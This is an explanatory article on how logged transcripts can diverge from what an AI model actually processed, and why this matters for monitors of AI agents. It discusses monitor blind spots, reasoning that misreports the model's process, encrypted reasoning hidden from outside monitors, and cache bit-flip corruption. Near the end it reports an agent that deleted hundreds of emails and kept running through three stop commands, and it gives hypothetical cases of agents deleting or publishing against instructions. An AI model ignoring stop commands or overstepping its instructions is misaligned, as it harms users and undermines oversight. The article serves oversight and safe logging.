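# When a model's internal state differs from the logged conversation: causes, checks and safeguards

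## From logged messages to the state a model computes with

Companies that run AI systems keep records of what those systems did. People or programs read the records to look for mistakes and misconduct, and at some leading AI companies this is now routine. The record of a conversation is called its log, or transcript. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how separate AI models ("monitors") read the transcripts of AI agents after the fact and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers to judge. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools, such as a file editor or a web search.

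A model works from a list of numbers that software prepares from the messages, and from a much larger store of intermediate results that the model computes from that list. The log often shows what the model was working from, but several pieces of software handle the conversation along the way, and most of them can change something without changing the log. Following one short exchange from start to finish helps show how.

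### From the chat window to the next token

Suppose a user asks Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable language model from Alibaba, whether the Rhine or the Danube is longer. The question goes first to the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and manages the conversation history. The harness puts the question into a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. It may also add a lot of material that the user never wrote. All of this belongs to the context, the full token sequence supplied to the model for one response. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, counts the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tool results, documents and tool definitions as context.

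A language model can only continue a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a template first turns the list of messages into one string. In Qwen's format, each turn consists of an opening marker, the role's name, the message and a closing marker. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that templates usually also add the opening of an assistant turn at the end, because without it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Formats can differ even between models built from the same base model, such as the guide's two examples, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which use different markers for the same roles.

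Some templates add text that the user doesn't see in the chat window. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5 had a default system prompt naming the model and its maker, which Qwen3 dropped. If a developer switches off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning, the template inserts an empty pair of reasoning tags.

Next, a tokenizer splits the string into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen's *Key Concepts* gives a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, with three to four English characters per token; the word "tokenization" becomes "token" and "ization". Templates already include the special start and end tokens, but some tokenizers add them again by default, so a developer who formats the text first and tokenizes it later can end up with duplicates that hurt the model's performance. The logged messages would look the same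 either way, so it is safer to define a match between log and input by their tokens than by their readable text.

Now the model starts to compute. It consists of a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-8B, and each layer lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The mechanism is attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer design behind most current language models, defines as

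$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold a query, a key and a value for each token. Each is a vector (a short list of numbers), and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. A token's key determines how strongly later tokens draw on it, and its value is what they get from it. The query comes from the token the model is currently processing, and the better it matches a key, the higher the score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

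If the only two tokens are "Danube", with a scaled score of 2, and "longer", with a scaled score of 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The output is then 0.73 times the value vector for "Danube" plus 0.27 times the value vector for "longer". If the entry for "Danube" disappears, the weight on "longer" rises to 1, because the formula has no term for a missing token.

The model processes the whole input in one pass, called prefill, and stores every key and value in the KV cache. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it computes one query, key and value per attention head, reads the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens, and adds the new key and value to the cache. According to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), caching reduces the computation for the next token after $L$ tokens, in a model with $N$ layers, from an amount proportional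 to $NL^2$ to one proportional to $NL$.

Storing the state takes much more memory than storing the tokens. Qwen's card for the 8B model lists 8 key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) in each of 36 layers. Each head stores a key and a value, which makes 576 vectors for every token of the conversation. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 136 kilobytes per token for Google's Gemma 3 4B. A token's number fits in three bytes, which is an obvious reason to log the tokens and discard the state.

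### Why the tokens can be enough

Keeping just the tokens is safe only if the state can be recovered from them, and for an ordinary transformer it can, at least in principle. The vector that enters the first layer for a token depends only on which token it is. Each layer multiplies the vectors it receives by fixed weight matrices to get keys and values (keys also undergo a rotation that encodes the token's position), mixes in the values of earlier tokens by the attention formula, and passes the result to the next layer. So if the token sequence determines the vectors entering one layer, it also determines those entering the next, and so on to the last layer. With fixed weights and settings, the full set of keys and values is therefore a function $S(x)$ of the token sequence $x$, so the same $x$ gives the same state.

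This holds even though models usually draw the next token at random from a probability distribution. Once drawn, the token becomes part of $x$, and the log can record it like any other token.

Two servers with identical weights can compute different states from identical tokens if their settings differ. For example, Qwen3-8B handles 32,768 tokens natively and up to 131,072 with YaRN, an add-on that rescales the position encoding. With YaRN on, the notable open-source serving programs apply the same scaling factor to every input, however short, so the setting can change the model's state even in a brief conversation. If the log omits this setting, a reader can't tell from it which state the model computed.

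There is good evidence for the principle on small models. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without the cache on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, always taking the most probable token, and got the same tokens every time. They describe the reconstruction of the cache as exact to the last bit, but that is too strong in practice. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that cached and uncached runs in the common 16-bit format FP16 can produce different text, so the principle holds only up to rounding.

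Qasim and colleagues also point out that a model's next output depends only on its internal vectors at that moment, however they were produced. This is why a recomputed state can replace the original. It also means that a state from some other source works just as well as the original, and nothing in the computation marks it as foreign.

### Two conditions, and two ways to fail them

Take a single response. Let $x_{\text{log}}$ be the tokens in the log, $x_{\text{sent}}$ the tokens that the model received, and $S_{\text{used}}$ the cached state that it read while answering. The log matches if

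1. $x_{\text{log}} = x_{\text{sent}}$, and
2. $S_{\text{used}} = S(x_{\text{sent}})$ up to rounding.

Together these give $S_{\text{used}} = S(x_{\text{log}})$ up to rounding, so someone with the log, the weights and the settings could rebuild the state the model used. There is an input mismatch if the sent and logged tokens differ, and a state mismatch if the tokens agree but the state is still wrong. A system can have both faults at once, but it makes sense to establish the tokens first, because computing $S(x_{\text{sent}})$ requires knowing $x_{\text{sent}}$.

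The river question is an example of input mismatch. Qwen3-8B recalls the length of each river in its reasoning, then answers that the Danube is longer. The user asks by how much. Before the model receives this second question, Qwen3's template strips the reasoning from every reply before the latest user message, so the model has to come up with the lengths again. A log that kept the reasoning shows both lengths followed by the difference, and a reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model subtracted the lengths in the logged reasoning. Qwen recommends removing the reasoning, so this is not a malfunction. But one continuous transcript cannot match both responses, because the reasoning was in the context for the first and absent for the second. Whether a log matches therefore has to be judged separately for each response.

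As an example of a state mismatch, suppose the user's first message also mentioned a daughter's geography homework, and the user later deletes that sentence. The harness sends the shortened text and logs it correctly. To save time, the server removes the deleted sentence's entries from the cache and keeps the rest. But the model computed the later entries while the sentence was still there. *KVEraser* (2026), a paper on erasing text from a cache, explains that each token's cached state depends on its entire prefix, so everything after the cut is contaminated. The exact remedy is to run prefill again from the cut onward, which can take far more computation than the size of the deletion suggests. Without it, the next answer might be written for a schoolchild, and nothing in the log would explain why.

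Changing a single bit of a model's state can change its output. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, flipped single bits in cached values. In one case, a request that had produced the example names "Hydrogen" and "Helium" produced "Hydrogen" and "Oxygen" instead, in otherwise fluent text. They injected the faults in software, where they could choose any bit, and nobody has shown that an attacker could hit a chosen block through the hardware. A checksum catches such a flip, which someone reading the transcript would miss. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, damaged the cached keys of older models more crudely, also leaving prompts and weights unchanged.

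Outright corruption is probably the rarer worry. Three ordinary ways of saving money or memory already bear on the two conditions:

- Prefix caching reuses the KV cache of an opening stretch of text that several requests share, such as a system prompt. The open-source serving program vLLM has done this by default since version 0.6.0. The log still matches as long as the reused entries came from the same tokens under the same weights and settings.
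- Compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a shorter summary. In the version that Anthropic's *Context editing* describes for developers' own software, the default threshold is 100,000 tokens, after which the model writes a summary and the software puts it in place of the entire history. A log that goes on displaying the original messages then has an input mismatch, quite apart from what the summary left out.
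- Cache eviction removes some tokens' entries from the KV cache. Typically the server scores each token for importance and keeps only as many as a fixed budget allows, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) sets out. Within a live conversation the loss is final: *BellowsKV* (2026) notes that a dropped token is gone for every later query. The log and the input both still contain it, so this is a state mismatch.

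Engineers also say "eviction" when a server discards a shared prefix that no request is using. This is harmless because the server recomputes the prefix the next time a request uses it.

### What a monitor reads, and what it infers

Monitors differ in how much of the conversation they read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors that read only a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), only its actions and answer, or all its messages. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked substantially better than reading the actions and answer alone. The security blog ai.rud.is reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that one of Anthropic's internal monitors reads only what the model wrote, while another also reads the prompt, at sampling rates from 25 percent of certain tool calls down to 0.02 percent of miscellaneous traffic.

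The structure of a transformer helps make written text very valuable to a monitor. Information flows from lower layers to higher ones and can return to the lower layers only through a token that the model writes and then reads. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps must therefore pass through text at some point. This argument applies to the tokens the model actually processed, so it doesn't support relying on a log that contains different ones.

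A monitor infers from the log what the model knew when it acted. It treats whatever appears above an action as available to the model, and whatever is missing as unavailable. But Anthropic offers developers a setting that clears old tool results on its servers before the prompt reaches the model, while the developer's software keeps the full history. By default, clearing starts at 100,000 input tokens and keeps only the three most recent tool uses. Suppose an agent reads a file that says not to touch a certain directory, works for several hours, and then deletes the directory. If the setting had cleared the file's contents, the model would have had a placeholder where the warning used to be. The deletion would look like defiance in the log, but the fault would lie in how someone configured the system. The opposite error is at least as serious. If a model follows an instruction that was in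 its context but is missing from the log, the action looks like the model's own idea.

Some logs don't contain the words the model produced. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic uses a smaller model to shorten and paraphrase passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude Fable 5 writes between tool calls, so that competitors can't train on the originals. Anthropic's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that customers send these blocks back with each request, so the model can use reasoning that someone inspecting the transcript cannot read. For several recent models, the API drops any block that comes from an unlinked account and continues without returning an error.

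A matching log would show what the model had to work with, but two other well-known problems would remain. First, written reasoning may misreport how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues call such reasoning an incomplete representation of the real process, and warn that the text can look benign while leaving out harmful reasoning. Second, a model may overlook something that is plainly in its context. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which newer models have since replaced, as monitors of coding agents. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity preceded the transcript, they missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as they did with the transcript alone. Periodic reminders in the prompt restored some of the lost accuracy.

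## Choosing what to record

A developer who wants a log that matches the model's input has to choose among five things to record: the chat on the screen, the harness's message history, the request the harness sends to the server, the token IDs the server makes from that request, and the cached state the model computes from the tokens. Each is closer to what the model used than the one before it, but fewer people can capture it.

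| What to record | Who can capture it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed chat | User or developer | System prompt, tool definitions, most tool results, hidden reasoning |
| Harness's history | Developer, or the user if the harness runs on the user's computer | Changes the harness makes while building a request, and everything later |
| Request as sent | Developer | Changes by gateways and the model provider, and the work of the template and tokenizer |
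| Token numbers | Whoever runs the model: the provider, or a developer hosting an open model | State mismatches |
| Cached state | Whoever runs the model | The readable text, unless someone stores the tokens too |

The displayed chat is the right record for settling a dispute about what the system told a user, but a poor one for judging why an agent acted as it did, because much of the agent's context is never displayed.

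The harness's history is the easiest to log because the software already keeps it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each session to the user's disk. But a file can look complete and still be missing content. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening these files to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

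By default, organisations that collect Claude Code's activity centrally get less information than the session file contains. According to Anthropic, the exported traces redact prompts, tool inputs and tool results unless someone enables their export. Even then, Claude Code truncates values at 60 KB by default, and it exports no output for a tool call that raised an error. A failed command with no output after it in the trace therefore doesn't show that the model received nothing.

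The request as sent is usually the best record available to a customer of a closed model. LangWatch, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, documents a Claude Code setting (`OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`) that captures the request and response of every model call. But the request can change after it leaves the harness. Poixe, a reseller of access to AI models, deletes reasoning items from its customers' requests because encrypted reasoning fails verification if the next request goes out under a different organisation's key. Poixe warns that agents may become less consistent from turn to turn and go back over their plans. A log made before the request reached Poixe would include reasoning that the model never received.

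Recording token numbers prevents such changes, but only the model's operator can capture the numbers. This is now easy for open models. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM returns the token numbers of both the prompt and the reply if the request includes `return_token_ids`. OpenAI's public API returns token usage and probabilities but no token numbers, according to the documentation of Agent Lightning, Microsoft's framework for training agents. The same documentation warns that different serving programs can turn identical requests into substantially different tokens, so running a public tokenizer over the request is not a reliable substitute.

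Customers of closed models can at least compare token counts to detect missing text. Anthropic offers a counting service that returns the size of a prompt before and after Anthropic's edits. In the documentation's example, the count falls from 70,000 tokens to 25,000. Customers can't tell from the counts which text was removed, or whether text was replaced with other text of the same length.

### What the state costs to keep

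The cached state is the only one of the five records that would reveal every state mismatch, so it is worth working out why hardly anyone would keep it. For each of the 576 vectors (2 × 36 × 8) that Qwen3-8B stores per token, Qwen's configuration file gives 128 numbers in BF16, a format that uses 2 bytes per number. The state therefore takes

$$2 \times 36 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 147{,}456\ \text{bytes per token}.$$

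A conversation of 100,000 tokens, which this model can handle only with YaRN switched on, therefore has about 14.7 GB of state, nearly as much as the model's weights, which take about 16 GB in the same format. The token numbers take 400 kB at 4 bytes each, which is 36,864 times less than the state. A thousand such conversations would need 14.7 TB for the state and 400 MB for the tokens.

Agents make the token log somewhat bigger, because every call to the model resends the conversation so far. If an agent makes 50 calls and its context grows evenly to 100,000 tokens, storing each prompt in full takes about 10 MB. Storing only the new tokens at each step reduces this to 400 kB, but works only if the earlier tokens haven't changed. Comparing hashes of the earlier tokens can confirm this, and a SHA-256 hash takes only 32 bytes, however long the input.

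A digest can confirm that two copies agree, but nobody can get the text back from it. This gives a simple rule for what to store:

- Store in full whatever a reviewer may have to read or run again: the tokens (or the request, where the tokens are out of reach), the model's raw output, and the settings.
- Store long passages that recur in many requests, such as a system prompt or a set of tool definitions, once in full. Each request can then refer to them by digest.
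- Store only a digest of things that are large and that someone else keeps or can rebuild, mainly the model's weights and the cached state.

A digest of the state has a narrower use than a digest of the tokens. It can confirm that the server read the same bytes it wrote earlier, but not that they agree with a state recomputed later on another machine, because the two may differ by rounding and a single changed bit gives a different digest. An operator who suspects a state mismatch in one serious case can store the 14.7 GB cache, but has to save it before the server reuses the memory.

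### How the input changes without any summary

Compaction is the most drastic way for a log and an input to part company, but plenty of smaller changes happen without it.

Chat templates are one cause. As in the river example, Qwen3's default template removes the reasoning before the latest user message, and in an agent that message often comes from software. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post about the open-source training framework Miles, gives the example of Terminus-2, a harness that passes terminal output to the model in the user role. Other harnesses use that role for notices such as "Parse failed". Each of these messages becomes the latest user message, so an agent running on Qwen3 under Terminus-2 can lose its earlier reasoning after every command, even though no person has typed anything since the task began. A reader who counts only human messages would misjudge which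 reasoning the template removed.

The rule also changes between model versions. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and their successors keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, whereas older Opus and Sonnet models keep only the current turn's reasoning. OpenAI made a similar switch with GPT-5.6. A developer who upgrades the model without changing the stored history may therefore send the same messages but get a different context. This is reason enough to record the exact model version in the log.

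Harnesses and providers also insert text. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude save notes to files. If a developer combines it with the automatic clearing of old tool results, Anthropic's system warns Claude to save important information when the conversation nears the clearing threshold. In a log without this warning, Claude would seem to start taking notes for no reason. Settings can also change the prompt. Anthropic writes the thinking configuration and the effort level (how much work the model puts into a response) into the prompt, so changing either one changes the tokens even when every message stays the same.

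Even a short addition to a system prompt can affect output quality. On April 16, 2026, after weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that broader tests then found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and that the company withdrew the instruction on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who reported finding the wording in the system prompt after that date. A stored copy of the system prompt for each request would settle such a disagreement in minutes.

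Truncation can affect the input, the output or the log. A harness may shorten a long tool result or drop the oldest messages to make a conversation fit. The log then contains more than the model received. If the logging software cuts the text, as Claude Code's telemetry does at 60 KB, the log contains less. Claude Code attaches a flag and the original length to a tool result that it cuts, which is worth copying. OpenAI warns that a model can reach its output limit while still reasoning, before it writes anything visible. The log then shows an empty reply to a request that may have used thousands of tokens, and only the response's status field records the reason.

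Tokens can change even when the text stays the same. In October 2025, vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* described how this happens when software stores a model's output as text and later turns it back into tokens. Many token sequences decode to the same text, and a model can generate any of them, but a tokenizer always picks one standard split. For example, a model might write "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer splits it into "HAV" and "ING". NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* also traces the problem to information lost in converting tokens to text.

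Tool calls are especially prone to this. The server parses the model's text into a structured object, and the template later turns the object back into text. In LMSYS's example, the model wrote a call with no spaces after the commas and colons, and the next prompt contained the same call with spaces, which changed the tokens but not the meaning. vLLM notes that some parsers also repair faulty calls, which is more serious because the log would then show a valid call where the model had made a mistake.

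vLLM names differing templates as another cause, since a single LLaMA model can work with several. Both vLLM and LMSYS care about all this because of reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts a model according to how well its attempts turned out. The program has to evaluate the tokens that the model actually chose, or training may become unstable. That is a different concern from a log-keeper's, and neither post measures how far a different split changes a model's behaviour in use. Someone reading a transcript can ignore the split of "HAVING". Someone replaying it can't, because the state is a function of the tokens. Repaired tool calls matter to both.

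### Claude Code's missing reasoning

The best-documented input mismatch in a widely used product began on March 26, 2026. It affected Claude Code sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on April 10. The account below follows Anthropic's own report unless otherwise cited.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls are available on later turns. It also relies on prompt caching, but the server discards the cached prompt after a period of inactivity, so resuming a long session uses more of the user's usage limit. InfoQ quotes an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens of context returns after an hour and uses a large share of the limit on a single message.

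Anthropic planned to send less text when a session had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code would ask the API to clear old reasoning once, then go back to sending the full history. It used the API's existing option for clearing reasoning, with a setting (`keep: 1`) that preserved only the latest part.

The option stayed on by mistake, so once a session had passed the one-hour mark, every later request in that process had the API clear the older reasoning again. If a user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the API counted the message as the start of a new turn and also removed the reasoning behind the work in progress. The model carried on with less and less of a record of the reasons for its actions.

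Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Some also complained that they were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected, which Anthropic believes had the same cause. Each removal of reasoning changed an earlier part of the prompt, so the server could not reuse its cache from that point on.

The faulty change got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, and Anthropic's own staff using the product. One reason is that the bug appeared only when someone resumed an idle session. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to detect. One, a server-side test of how messages queue, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

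The symptoms were also hard to separate from the effects of other changes. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 and reversed this on April 7. The instruction to write less followed on April 16. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the lost reasoning. It later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant repositories, the reviewer found the bug when using Opus 4.7 but not when using Opus 4.6.

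InfoQ also describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. It found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower. This fits Anthropic's account, but because the changes overlapped, the audit can't show how much of the shift came from the missing reasoning and how much from the lower effort setting.

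Recording the `context_management.applied_edits` list would have revealed the bug. The API includes this list in its response when it clears something from a conversation. For reasoning, each entry gives the number of turns cleared (`cleared_thinking_turns`) and tokens removed (`cleared_input_tokens`). If the feature had worked as intended, one entry would have appeared when the user came back, and none afterwards. With the bug, an entry would have appeared in response after response, and the number of cleared turns would have risen as the session went on. An alert for a second clearing in the same session, without another idle hour in between, would have caught the bug with the first affected user.

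The harness's history would not have helped, because Anthropic clears reasoning on its servers, like old tool results, and leaves the harness's copy intact. A monitor reading that history would have seen an agent explain its plan and then act as though it had never made one. The request as sent would have contained the clearing option, so a careful reader who knew what the option did could have spotted the bug there. The usage figures should also have shown fewer tokens read from the cache, though this was a weaker clue.

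### Reasoning that customers can store but not read

The reasoning went missing in the Claude Code case. With most current closed models, the customer's log can contain all of the reasoning, but in an unreadable form.

In Anthropic's reasoning blocks, the `signature` field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the `thinking` field holds readable text, which is empty by default on recent models. If the developer asks for readable text, a different model writes a summary, which the model that did the reasoning never receives. When the developer sends a block back, Anthropic's server uses the signature and ignores any text the developer has added to a `thinking` field that was originally empty. A log-keeper should therefore label the readable reasoning as a summary written by another model.

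OpenAI's version works similarly. If a customer asks OpenAI not to store responses, each reasoning item includes an `encrypted_content` field, which the customer saves and sends back with later requests. The model may not receive every item in a request. With the setting `current_turn`, the server leaves old items out of the context even if they are still in the request. The response's `reasoning.context` field shows the mode that actually applied, and `input_transformations` gives a reason for each item the API removed, such as a change of model or organisation.

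Only the provider can monitor the full reasoning, because only the provider can decrypt it. Customers can monitor only summaries, visible messages and actions, so encrypted items can carry content from one response to the next without outside monitors seeing it. Monitoring is also harder for providers when customers don't want their data stored. For customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement, OpenAI has designed Private Safety Processing, in which the customer controls the storage and OpenAI can still run automated safety monitoring. OpenAI planned to begin introducing it in September 2026.

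Customers should still keep the encrypted items, because they may later need the provider's help with an investigation, and nobody could rebuild the context without those items. Software that saves only `thinking` blocks loses the `redacted_thinking` blocks, which Anthropic uses when it withholds part of the reasoning for safety. Deleting a password from the readable messages may also leave a copy in the encrypted reasoning. Anthropic advises developers who remove secrets from a history to remove every reasoning block after the point where the secret first appeared.

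To stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning, Anthropic now ties each encrypted reasoning block to the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it. If a harness changes any of these and sends the block back, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. This applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models. Such an error is worth logging because it is a sign that the harness has rewritten its own history.

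However, edits on Anthropic's own servers never trigger the check on these models, so it would have missed a fault like Claude Code's. OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2. That check removes reasoning if someone inserts or edits content before it, but not if someone deletes a whole item. If a harness dropped a tool result that contained a warning, the request would pass.

### Fields to record and a routine comparison

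For each response, a developer should record:

- **Identity:** the time, the conversation, the response that this one continues, and the exact model version that answered. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code hands tasks to the smaller Haiku model more often than users expect, which they could see only in verbose logs.
- **The request as sent:** the system prompt, tool definitions, all messages in order, and every reasoning item, readable or not.
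- **Settings:** reasoning mode and effort, options for clearing or truncation, and the output limit. Changes made during a conversation need an entry of their own. With OpenAI's `configuration_update`, for example, the response continues to report the original effort level after an update has replaced it.
- **Tokens:** the numbers for input and output where the server provides them, and otherwise the counts, including how many tokens came from the cache.
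- **Changes by the provider:** `applied_edits`, `input_transformations`, `reasoning.context`, or whatever the provider calls its equivalents. An empty list is worth storing too, because it distinguishes "no changes" from "nobody recorded them".
- **Output:** the raw text before any parser touches it, the parsed tool calls, and the reason the model stopped.
- **Cuts:** for anything the logging software shortens, a flag, the original length and a digest of the whole.

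A developer who hosts the model also needs to record the chat template, the tokenizer version, position settings such as YaRN, and hashes of the weights and any adapter. Most of these change rarely, so the log can just reference a stored configuration.

LMSYS has published a good example of how to compare the records. The program Miles keeps a running list of the tokens in each task. After the task, it puts the complete message history through the chat template again and compares the result with the list. It first checks that the markers between messages come in the same order, then decodes the text between the markers and compares that, because comparing token by token would flag every harmless difference in how the text was split. It treats any difference in the markers, or in text that the model didn't write, as a bug. It records differences in the model's own text in a file as non-critical,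 because stray spaces and unclosed reasoning tags make some of them unavoidable.

Log-keepers can adopt most of this, but they shouldn't copy the leniency towards the model's own text. Miles can be lenient because its templates never remove reasoning. In Claude Code, all the missing material was text the model had written, so the same rule would have classed it as non-critical. It is safer to ignore only changes in spacing and to flag any reasoning block, sentence or tool call that appears on only one side. Customers of closed models can run the same comparison on the messages in a request, but only up to the point where the request leaves their software. After that, they depend on the provider's own list of changes.

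A second comparison needs no template. LMSYS's standard for training requires the prompt and response of one turn to form the exact beginning of the next turn's prompt. A developer can test this by storing the length and digest of the whole sequence after each response. When the next prompt arrives, the software computes the digest of its beginning, up to the stored length, and checks that it matches the stored one. For 400 kB of tokens, this takes about a millisecond.

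As long as the test succeeds, one continuous transcript is accurate for every response so far. When it fails, the log needs a separate copy of the input from that response onward. Some failures are harmless, and developers can list these exceptions for each model. GLM-4.7, for instance, ends its turn with the marker that opens the next message, and the harness may have to replace it with a marker for a different role. With Qwen3's default template, the test correctly fails whenever the template removes old reasoning, because the model's input has changed.

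Both comparisons take little enough compute to run on every request, and running them only in a test suite would miss too many faults. LMSYS runs its comparison before accepting changes to the software, which catches only the faults that its tests trigger. The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, on a version without the experiments that hid it. Such sessions are much more likely to occur in live traffic than in tests.

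## Checking what a summary keeps

Compaction is a common reason why the start of a new input no longer matches the previous one. It replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is usually very short. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted contexts of 100,000 tokens into summaries that averaged between 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the model, prompt and material. Such a summary omits nearly everything, so the log-keeper has to check whether any of the omitted material still mattered.

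A summary can leave out most of a conversation, including old file listings and abandoned drafts, and an agent can reread its files. But the summary should keep instructions about how to do the work, because they often exist only in the conversation. If it leaves one out, the model no longer has that instruction, even though it still appears in the transcript.

### From the trigger to the next input

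Most harnesses compact a conversation when it reaches a set size. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90 to 95 percent of the context window. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, defaults to 90 percent (UK AISI, *Compaction*). In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* gave a default of 150,000 tokens for automatic compaction on the company's servers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer version, in which the developer's software decides when to request a summary.

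A model writes the summary, usually the one doing the task. Its instructions focus on finishing the task. Anthropic's default prompt tells the model to include anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't mention rules. Developers can replace this prompt with their own.

Some material bypasses the summary. Chen (2026) notes in *Governance Decay* that Microsoft's Agent Framework, for example, preserves system messages. Anthropic's newer version can also keep the last few turns word for word. In the automatic version, the developer's software has to pause after the summary and put those turns back. The model's next input then consists of the system prompt and tool definitions, the summary, any preserved turns, and whatever comes next.

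The developer's log may contain messages that the model didn't receive. With Anthropic's automatic compaction, the software appends each response to the message history as usual, and the API drops everything before the summary. The request as sent is normally the best record a customer has, but here it can contain the whole conversation when the model receives only the part from the summary onward. Comparing digests of successive requests won't reveal this, because each request extends the one before. The log-keeper has to find the latest compaction block and treat the messages before it as dropped. The newer version avoids the problem because the software replaces the summarised messages with the block.

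OpenAI's server can also compact the context while a response is streaming. It puts a compaction item into the stream and continues from the shorter context. The text before and after that item comes from different inputs, so the log should record both inputs.

### One context, compared line by line

In an invented example, an agent is putting a museum's spring programme on its website. It has drafted 15 of the 24 pages, and the user has approved three, which are now live. The harness then compacts the conversation.

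| Before compaction | After compaction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: "Never delete a live page." | The same words | Kept |
| User: "Put the 24 spring events on the website." | "Goal: put 24 spring events online." | Kept |
| User: "Show me each page before you publish it." | "User has approved the first three pages." | Rule lost |
| User: "Leave ticket prices alone, finance is checking them." | Nothing | Rule lost |
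| User: "British spelling, please." | "Use British spelling." | Kept |
| Tool result: list of 15 draft files | "15 of 24 pages drafted." | Shortened, but the files are still on disk |
| Nothing | "Next: draft the other nine and publish everything." | Added |

The third row is easy to get wrong. A reviewer who searches the summary for "approval" will find the word and could wrongly conclude that the rule was kept, but the new line only describes what the user did and contains no instruction for the agent to wait. Checking only the old rules would also miss the last row, because that instruction has no counterpart in the old context. The reviewer therefore has to look for each old rule in the new context, then trace each instruction in the summary back to the old context.

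Suppose the agent now publishes the other 21 pages. As in the earlier case of the deleted directory, a monitor that reads the full history would probably report that the agent defied the rule, even though the rule was no longer in the agent's context. A monitor that reads only the new context would report nothing, because the agent would appear to be carrying out its next step.

The full history can mislead people even before anything goes wrong. A careful supervisor about to leave the agent running overnight might check that it has to ask before publishing. The rule is near the top of the transcript, and the agent has followed it three times.

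### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

Something like this may have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, when she was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot in which she tells the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it continues to run commands. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent and kill the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

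The compaction explanation comes from Yue, who wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to her. The explanation is plausible, but only the summary itself could confirm it, and the screenshot shows only messages and commands. Windows Central quotes Yue as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, might have missed something, and hadn't figured that part out yet. Losing the original instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent ignored three new ones.

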